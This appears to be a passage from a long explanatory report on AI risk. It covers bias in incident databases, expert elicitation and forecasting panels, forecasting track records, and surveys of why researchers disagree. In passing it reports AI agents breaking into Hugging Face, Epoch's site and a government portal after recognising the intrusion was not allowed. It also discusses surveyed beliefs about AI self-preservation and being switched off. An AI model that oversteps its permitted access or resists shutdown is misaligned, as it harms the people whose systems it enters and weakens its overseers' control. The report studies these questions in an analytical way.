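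Uneven reporting can greatly distort the totals in an incident database. Suppose scammers make 1,000 deepfakes and the press reports 100 of them, while lenders' scoring models wrongly reject 10,000 people and only 10 of those rejections become public. The database would contain ten times as many deepfakes as wrongful rejections, even though the rejections were ten times as common.

People harmed by scoring models often do not know there is anything to report, as with the biased health-care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, according to Booth. Discrimination may have become less common, or reporters may have shifted their attention to chatbots.

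Even when victims find out, their cases may take years to appear in public records. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly based on a face recognition lead. The case entered the AI Incident Database in 2026.

Slow and diffuse harms pose a different problem because they don't consist of events. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an "issue" instead of an incident if it reports a statistical disparity without identifiable cases. The rule is sensible for a database of events, but it keeps some of the best evidence out of the totals. A study showing that a tool disadvantages thousands of people may not add to the incident count, even though a single lawyer citing an invented court case does. Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth that privacy problems, disinformation and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident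 but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

The OECD's monitor includes some diffuse harms, though not consistently. It classified as an incident a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs, partly because of AI. It classified as a hazard a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

Atherton and McGregor also expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news to be over-represented in the records, and say that an absence of records doesn't show an absence of incidents. Local journalists in Kosovo, for example, had already written about the harm there, but few people elsewhere knew about it until one editor went looking.

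### How the four views read the same record

Records of accidents and misuse give considerable support to researchers who think the risks are overstated. Waymo's cars have a far lower injury rate than human drivers, yet their accidents still make headlines. The known break-ins by AI agents did little lasting damage, and LeCun calls such incidents totally preventable, but nobody prevented these. Three months after the attack on Hugging Face, agents run by a company whose business is testing AI safety targeted Epoch's website.

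Researchers such as Gebru and Mitchell, who think present harm is understated, treat the totals as a minimum. Atherton agrees on that point, since he told Booth that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI harms. But no one can tell from the totals how much higher the true number is. To show that a particular harm is common, these researchers need studies like Obermeyer's, in which someone obtains the records and counts the people who never complained.

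Narayanan and Kapoor could cite Waymo as an example of how an ordinary technology should work. The company measures its crashes, the government collects the reports, and a state can take the cars off freeways before anyone is hurt. The rise in fraud also fits their expectation that much of the harm will come from people who misuse AI. Agents fit their view less well. In the Australian case, a government did not learn for about three months that an agent had breached a government portal, and until then ordinary regulation had nothing to act on.

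Bengio and Amodei are more interested in how the record is changing. They could point out that incapable systems account for a shrinking share of incidents and deliberate harm for a growing one, as one would expect if AI were becoming more useful to criminals. But the shares could change this way without any system improving. If blunders stay at 100 a year while scams rise from 100 to 300, the share of blunders falls from a half to a quarter. The agents' cases are more direct evidence for Bengio and Amodei's view, because earlier chatbots couldn't have done these things. Researchers can't tell whether agents are getting worse or just doing more work unless OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many tasks their agents carry out and how thoroughly the companies check them.

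## How far experts can put numbers on likelihood and severity

Incident records can't give the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened, and for most smaller harms nobody has the data to calculate a rate. Some researchers therefore ask specialists for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. In one recent panel, specialists estimated a roughly one in five chance that a single kind of AI risk would lead to catastrophe within five years. Another recent panel's answers imply a lower chance over roughly the same period, even though the event it considered could be thousands of times less deadly.

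### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which specialists answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds. After the first round, in September 2025, the team showed participants the spread of ratings and the reasons people gave. They could then revise their answers in October and again in November. Anonymity helps participants respond to the quality of an argument rather than the fame of the person making it. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

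The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked for a company that builds the most advanced AI. The team invited many of them directly but also let people nominate themselves. The team admits that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

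The study divides AI risk into 24 kinds, from toxic content to systems that pursue their own goals. Participants rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so each figure comes from 34 to 163 people. This restriction keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also means that the people who rated a risk had often chosen to work on it, presumably because they thought it serious.

For each risk, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" covered not only more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses but also comparable harm that is hard to count, such as the global collapse of democracy. Participants did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective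 efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe by late 2030 for the five risks with the highest overall severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can deceive people, hack computers, help design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own behaviour. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems.

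Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks came out above 10%, compared with five under mitigations. Those five were the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Even with mitigations, none of the 24 fell below 5%. Participants evidently think that ordinary efforts would nearly halve the largest risks. However, the team deliberately didn't specify these efforts, so one participant may have pictured a treaty and another a few company policies.

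It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one figure. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the risks overlap. An attack with an AI-designed virus could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and governments' failure to regulate AI. If one event would set off all 18, the chance would be only 10%. MIT Sloan's announcement of the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), therefore warns against adding up the figures.

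### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, runs the other panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey that tracks what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public expect from AI. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events. The same people answer repeatedly, so the institute can see who changes their mind and eventually check whose forecasts were right.

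Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The public was therefore much less worried about such an event than the specialists were. These results count against the view, held by many researchers, that the public worries too much, at least for disasters of this size.

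Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. Assuming the event happens at some point, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked for one estimate in case AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and another in case it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert answered as follows:

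| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

### Why the two panels seem to disagree

To compare the panels, we need the forecasting panel's estimate for the next few years. Its experts gave 62% by 2050 and, if the event happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15%

The same calculation for superforecasters gives 17.5%. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%, even though its period ends slightly earlier. Both panels used $100 billion as the threshold for financial damage, but the Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. Fifty deaths would count only as "substantial" on the Delphi scale, two levels below "catastrophic".

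Any event that kills a million people also kills at least 50. If severity were measured only by deaths and money, nobody could consistently think a larger disaster was more likely than a smaller one.

Part of the puzzle could come from the multiplication. The median of several people's products isn't generally the product of their medians. In this invented example, three forecasters give the same chances for 2050 in both cases, and the same three timing estimates, but different people hold the timing estimates:

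| Forecaster | Event by 2050 | Case 1: by 2031 if it happens | Case 1: product | Case 2: by 2031 if it happens | Case 2: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% | 25% | 22.5% |
| B | 62% | 10% | 6% | 50% | 31% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Median | 62% | 25% | 6% | 25% | 22.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 15% in both cases, but the median forecaster believes 6% in one and 22.5% in the other. The panel's true figure could therefore be a little above the Delphi study's 21.5%, but with such a low threshold for deaths, we would expect it to be far above that.

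The Delphi study also reports means, which a few high estimates can raise a lot. If seven out of ten specialists say 5% and three say 60%, the mean is 21.5% and the median is 5%. A similar effect may have raised the study's means, since Saeri and colleagues report that their participants disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean for extremely bad outcomes was nearly twice the median. The Delphi team has published its data, so anyone can check how large the effect is in that study.

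Many Delphi participants may have been thinking of harms other than deaths or financial loss. The severity scale has ten columns, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, and it counts "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy" as catastrophic. According to MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, participants had to choose the highest level that applied if several types of harm were possible. Someone who expects AI to end privacy but not to kill anyone would therefore give a high probability of catastrophe. The forecasting panel's question, by contrast, counts only deaths and damage.

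That question also requires the harm to come from an event, whereas the Delphi study asked how much harm a risk would cause over five years. One Delphi participant thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the harm from AI discrimination under $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. Over five years this comes to $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophe, without any dramatic incident. Losses from fraud can add up in the same way. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, though AI played no part in much of it.

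Participants may not have agreed on a baseline either. One asked whether the study meant total harm or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo" (marginal risk). An expert who counted all fraud involving AI would give a much higher figure than one who subtracted the fraud criminals would have committed without it.

The answer format probably raised the figures too. A participant with no idea what to expect, who split their points evenly across the five severity levels, would put catastrophe at 20%. The participants didn't all do this, because their average severity for the worst risks was about 3.5 on the five-step scale and an even split gives 3. But a probability such as 0.1% looks odd when catastrophe is one of only five options. This may be why participants gave even toxic content at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place.

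Finally, the Delphi participants specialise in AI risk, while the forecasting panel includes economists and industry scientists who may rarely think about it. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that experts in a 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. But superforecasters gave the higher figure for the smaller AI disaster in 2026, so the two groups seem to differ mainly about the worst cases.

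The experts therefore gave the one-in-five probability by 2030 to a mixture of outcomes, some of which wouldn't kill anyone, and not specifically to a million deaths. For catastrophes defined only by deaths, estimates are much lower. Saeri and colleagues mention earlier tournaments in which forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, and the forecasting panel's answers for a similar threshold range from 0.08% to 1%.

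### How well forecasters have predicted AI

None of these forecasts of disaster has come due, but many forecasts about AI's abilities have. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and by September 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI had progressed much faster than the participants expected:

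| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here, but perhaps only because people expect fast progress in the technology they work on. Experts on green technology also predicted faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

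Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably better than the typical individual forecast, but still didn't beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes the no-change rule's performance less impressive, because the rule would score well for years on questions about disasters but miss one that did happen.

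Forecasts made since then have also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. METR, an evaluation group, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In the spring of 2026, the forecasting panel's median expert predicted that this figure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

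Mathematics was the biggest surprise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven with a $1 million prize, until about 2054. OpenAI published its agents' solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, a writer who sits on the forecasting panel, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

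Even people who expected fast progress and feared it made mistakes in this direction. Epoch AI examined the forecasts that 421 people, mostly fairly new to the field, made for 2025. Three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were quite accurate. For example, they forecast a score of 40% on a very hard mathematics test, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

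### From forecasts of ability to forecasts of harm

Experts who keep underestimating what AI can do may also underestimate the harm, and some evidence supports this. The 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI thinks many of them were right that models would struggle to invent new kinds of weapon but underestimated how much models could help a beginner. However, OpenAI's rating describes what a model could help someone do, and it can go up even if nobody has tried to do it.

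Forecasts about effects on society don't all err in the same direction. The 421 forecasters expected about 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only 0.6% did. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. A system can arrive years earlier than forecast and still change little at first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

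One set of political forecasts is a closer comparison for harm because it covers events that experts feared. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked political scientists' predictions about 69 threats to American democracy, such as deadly violence over an election result. On average the experts gave these events a 45% chance, but 22% happened. When an expert was more than 90% sure, the event happened 61% of the time. The experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were hardly better than saying 50% every time.

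If the Delphi participants exaggerate by the same factor, their 21.5% should be about 10.5%. We don't know that they do, since AI and American politics are very different subjects. But the comparison shows that experts can be too gloomy about consequences even in a field where events are fairly familiar. An AI researcher could easily expect new abilities to arrive later than they do and also overestimate the harm they cause.

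The same study suggests a partial remedy. Little scored each forecast by squaring the gap between it and the result. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% every time scores 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20. Taking the median of all the experts lowered this to 0.17, and also correcting for their usual pessimism lowered it to 0.10. The correction came from the same events it was applied to, so it would probably help less with new ones. Nobody can yet make such a correction for AI disasters, because there are no past forecasts of them to learn from.

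The forecasting panel's two scenarios give another way to use what we know about capability. Suppose someone considers only slow and rapid progress, and accepts the panel's figures of 1% and 5% for a catastrophe by 2050. If they thought in 2025 that rapid progress had a 25% chance, their overall estimate was

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

Suppose experts put the chance of mass death from AI at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is fast. If they give fast progress a 25% chance, their overall estimate is 2%. If the events of 2026 then convince them that the chance of fast progress is 75%, the estimate becomes 4%. Having underestimated progress is therefore a good reason to double the figure, but not to multiply it by a hundred. The 1% and the 5% are the weak point, because they depend on the experts' idea of how a given level of AI would lead to mass death, and their record of predicting benchmark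 results doesn't test that idea.

We also can't pick out the better forecasters and trust their estimates of disaster. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to how large they thought the long-term risks were. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

### The case for using the numbers

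Risk estimates are easier to examine when experts give probabilities instead of verbal descriptions. Two researchers who both call cyberattacks "a serious risk" may have 1% and 30% in mind, and they won't discover the difference until somebody asks for a figure. The mismatch between the two panels is useful for the same reason. If the Delphi participants had only described catastrophe as "plausible", nobody would have noticed that they might be counting the loss of privacy as one.

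Comparisons within one panel are more reliable than the individual figures. An expert whose estimates are double what they should be will probably make the same error in both of the Delphi study's scenarios, so the ratio between the two estimates can still be about right. Rankings are less certain than they look, though. The study's 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap so much that a different group of similar experts could easily reverse their order.

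Supporters can also argue that the estimates matter even if they are inaccurate. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, says in MIT Sloan's announcement that nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. Even if the Delphi figures were ten times too high, a chance of about 2% in five years would still be far more than those industries accept. This is a good reason to look for cheap precautions, but the comparison is uneven because engineers calculate the chance of a crash from tested parts and millions of flights, while the 10% is an average of opinions.

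A government that refuses to use any estimate must still decide whether to spend money on defences, and that decision implies some view of the probability. Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, accepts that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", but told 80,000 Hours that it is very important to record what people believe and how their estimates compare.

### The case against

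Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, though the decimal point in 21.5% makes it look like a measurement. The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes how far the average might move if the team had asked other experts of the same kind. A reader may mistake it for the range in which the true risk lies. If all such experts share a mistaken assumption, the interval can be narrow and still not contain the true risk. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject such probabilities for AI catastrophe.

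Nobody can easily prove such a forecast wrong, either. Suppose one researcher gives a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years and another gives 1%. If nothing happens, the worried researcher had given that result 80% and the calm one 99%. The quiet years therefore improve the odds in favour of the calm researcher by a factor of only

0.99 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.24

Moving the odds by a factor of 20 would take about 14 independent forecasts of this kind, all without a catastrophe. The Delphi study covers 24 risks, but they overlap too much to count as 24 separate tests. By the time enough evidence had built up, people would be using different AI from the systems the forecasts were about.

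Even a clear outcome can be hard to score. The forecasting panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Disasters would be harder to score. In a case like the strike on the Iranian primary school, someone would have to decide whether the AI targeting system's reported role made the strike "AI-driven", and it would be even harder to judge whether AI had caused the collapse of democracy.

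These objections apply most to rare disasters and the Delphi study's less tangible harms, and less to forecasts of common harms that somebody already counts. The forecasting panel's median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2026 if AI progresses slowly, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's total includes crimes that didn't involve AI and omits losses that victims don't report, so it can't be used to measure how much harm AI does. But within months it can be used to check whether the experts' first prediction was too high or too low, and each later year's total will provide another check.

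## Why well-informed researchers disagree

Few disputes about AI risk are settled by checking forecasts against a published figure, such as the FBI's cybercrime total for 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists prominent researchers' guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from 0% for LeCun through about 50% for Hinton to almost 100% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. All three have worked in the field for years and can read the same papers, so unequal access to the evidence doesn't explain their disagreement.

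### A survey of 111 specialists

Severin Field looked for other explanations in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, plus about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, who work on preventing harm from advanced AI, came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field and paid for the study.

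Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write them, Field had a language model extract the main objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. These are seven of the nine, slightly shortened, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group:

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
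| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
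| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Two of the groups are tiny, as the averages are consistent with only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. If one person in industry had strongly disagreed with the first statement instead of strongly agreeing, the industry average would have been 3.29, practically the same as the academics'. One changed answer could not close the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. But people who join a fellowship on AI safety are bound to take the subject seriously, so that gap partly reflects where Field found the safety researchers.

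The two camps overlap, as they do in the AI Impacts survey. At least 20% of respondents (43 + 77 − 100) must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

The statements are about advanced AI, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think about systems in use. Field also asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and some of the answers bear more directly on systems in use. One respondent worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI. Another thought people wrongly picture a rogue machine when the danger is slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. Both could agree that catastrophic risk is overstated and still agree with Gebru and Bender about present harm.

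### Tools and agents

Field found that some beliefs tend to go together. People who think future AIs will be tools without goals are also more likely to think that we can just turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the other outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to try to preserve themselves and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

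The two outlooks help explain why people can read the same incident report and form opposite opinions. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will see the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of the equipment around the tool, much as LeCun described it. People who think of AI as an agent will be more interested in the agents' decision to go ahead after recognising that the intrusion was not allowed.

Experts' beliefs can be correlated without the experts splitting into two camps, just as height and weight are correlated without people falling into two distinct sizes. If half the respondents had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, would have been 2. It was 1.19, so many respondents must have given milder answers.

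The three groups gave similar ratings to the statement about self-preservation but differed much more about the off switch. An academic in this survey might well expect an advanced system to try to protect itself, but also expect people to be able to stop it. The disagreement is then mostly about how well people will control AI, which depends on engineering and how careful companies are, as well as on the nature of AI.

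Field connects the two outlooks to a distinction that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt drew between engineering and philosophy. In his terms, engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Philosophers ask what would happen with extremely capable systems, and accept thought experiments about things no current system could do. Because the philosophers' conclusions depend less on current incident records, more such records may not lead the two groups to agree.

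### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

Field's main explanation is that many sceptics don't know the literature on AI safety. Respondents rated their familiarity with several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But a table in the paper shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The 21% are those who said they knew it well or fairly well. Many experts do lack detailed knowledge of the idea, but fewer have never heard of it than the abstract suggests.

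People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity was associated with only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Much of that correlation may come from the seven safety researchers. If they rated their familiarity at 3.5 out of 4 on average, and familiarity made no difference among everyone else, then by a rough calculation their presence alone would produce a correlation of between −0.15 and −0.2.

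Another comparison is slightly stronger. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15%, or about four of 26, thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average score was 1.29, so excluding them leaves about four of 19, or 21%. That is still only half of 41%, but with four people the difference could easily be due to chance.

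Even a solid link between exposure to AI safety arguments and worry about AI wouldn't show that one causes the other. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to the main safety arguments, and Field leans toward the same explanation. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and a third factor could cause both.

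Suppose that half of 100 researchers expect AGI soon. Of these 50, 60% have read the safety literature and 60% are worried, but the readers are no more likely to be worried than the others. Among the 50 who don't expect AGI soon, both figures are 20%, and reading and worry are again unrelated. In total, 40 people have read the literature, and 20 of them (50%) are worried. Of the 60 who haven't read it, 20 (33%) are worried. Reading the literature appears to make researchers half again as likely to worry, even though it hasn't changed anyone's mind.

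The same problem affects the link between thought and concern that Grace and colleagues found in the much larger AI Impacts survey. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little.

An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about technology:

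- Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why machines may not do what people intend
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mainly about other technologies
- A dramatic near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

The fourth passage, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. People became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The passages had similar effects, though readers liked Russell's best.

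This is some evidence that showing sceptics the argument would not change their minds. Some of them read it and thought it was bad. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said the writer had naively extended a line on a graph. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a real shift of half a point. Five minutes with an excerpt is also not enough to learn the literature.

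### A longer conversation

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments for concern about advanced AI, and asked whether the arguments seemed valid. Five to six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work, according to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*.

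An hour of conversation therefore seems to have more effect than five minutes of reading. But Gates had no comparison group, and the researchers were reporting their own change of mind to the person who had tried to persuade them. "A lasting effect" also need not mean more concern, since someone new to the argument might have come away convinced it was wrong.

The sample probably leaned towards people who were willing to listen. Gates explained in an online comment that very few people replied to the invitations and that those who did were likely to be the friendly ones. Gates also said that the invitations didn't mention AI safety, which should have limited one kind of bias.

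Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. Gates calls the link weak but fairly consistent, and Field's results fit that description too. Believing that AGI would eventually happen mattered more, and was almost a prerequisite for being concerned. Similarly, UCL's respondents were more likely to name existential risk if they thought AGI was inevitable.

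Ignorance of the arguments explains some of the disagreement, though probably not most of it. Expectations about progress look more important. Field's survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% of respondents thought it was too far away to worry about. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which puts that expectation to the test. If the same people were surveyed again, and far fewer thought AGI was too far away to worry about but concern had stayed the same, expectations about timing could not have been the main cause of the disagreement.

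### The certainty trough

People might also disagree because some are closer to the technology than others. In *The Certainty Trough*, Donald MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, suggested that uncertainty is high among the people who make a technology, lowest among those one step away who use it or are committed to it (the trough), and high again among outsiders who distrust it or favour something else. He called it an oversimplification to expect that the people who build something trust it most and the people who know nothing about it are afraid.

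An engineer who builds a guidance system knows which tests went badly and which figures rest on guesses, while an officer who relies on it may see only the final accuracy figure. In AI, the engineer might correspond to someone who trains models, and the officer to a manager who buys them or a consultant who recommends them. If MacKenzie is right, the most confident claims about AI, whether hopeful or fearful, should come from people who work with AI systems but don't build them.

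O'Donovan and colleagues say that their UCL survey supports a similar idea, "distance lends enchantment", and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. Their published results fit this idea but don't test it. They asked respondents how much their job involves AI, and about 3,200 answered "mostly" and 850 "somewhat". They could have compared the two groups' uncertainty but don't report doing so.

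Researchers can have different worries without any of them being uncertain. For example, 50 researchers could each name a different danger as the greatest and be completely sure of their choice.

Where the survey allows a comparison, researchers look surer than the public. When asked what AI companies should be allowed to use as training data, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public in a separate British survey. This doesn't refute MacKenzie, who expected distant outsiders to be uncertain too. A proper test would require putting the same questions to model builders, to the executives and consultants in the middle, and to outsiders, and asking how confident each person is in every answer.

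Deciding who is a maker and who is a user would be difficult. Myanna Lahsen (2005) observed and interviewed climate scientists who work with computer models of the atmosphere, and found the two groups hard to separate because many sites and specialists contribute to one model. The same is true of AI, where an engineer who adapts another company's model for a hospital is both a user of the model and a maker of the product.

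Lahsen also found that makers were sometimes worse than certain users at noticing a model's flaws, although MacKenzie's curve, as Lahsen reads it, implies that makers are the best judges of their own work. With Epic's sepsis alarm, for example, it took researchers at a hospital that used the system to find its weaknesses.

The curve describes how certain people are, not how worried they are. An engineer who is unsure whether a model is safe could be more worried than a confident salesperson or less worried than a confident critic. The laboratory staff who signed the 2026 statement were close to the technology and worried about it, but their signatures don't show how certain they were.

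### Employers and incentives

A company's staff have obvious reasons to play down the risks of its products. Their pay may depend on sales, an admission of danger could help someone sue, and it is unpleasant to think that one's work hurts people. If these pressures were strong, researchers in industry should be consistently calmer than those in universities. The surveys show no such pattern:

- In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much.
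- In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were only about 14 of them. They were also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time.
- In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction was 5% in both sectors.
- Gates found no large difference in how the two sectors received the arguments, and noted that in AI Impacts' 2022 data people in industry were more worried.

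The category "industry" is too broad for these surveys to rule out an effect of employment. It includes researchers at both supermarket chains and OpenAI, but only those at OpenAI could damage their employer by calling advanced AI dangerous. The questions were also mostly about distant catastrophes. A bank's data scientist can talk freely about extinction but may be much more guarded about the bank's own credit model, and none of these surveys included questions about employers' own systems.

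Staff can also have reasons to exaggerate, because working on something that might destroy the world can make their jobs seem more important. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (2025), a public discussion at Princeton, someone asked Narayanan why AI is the only industry whose own people seem afraid of it. He answered that regulation can protect established companies from new competitors, a point Ng also makes, and that many people go into AI because they already believe it will change the world, for better or worse. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies human and machine intelligence (not the Margaret Mitchell who testified to the Senate), agreed.

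This second explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose that 10% of computer science graduates think AI could transform or destroy civilisation, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join a leading laboratory. Their share of the laboratory's staff will be

(0.1 × 5) ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%

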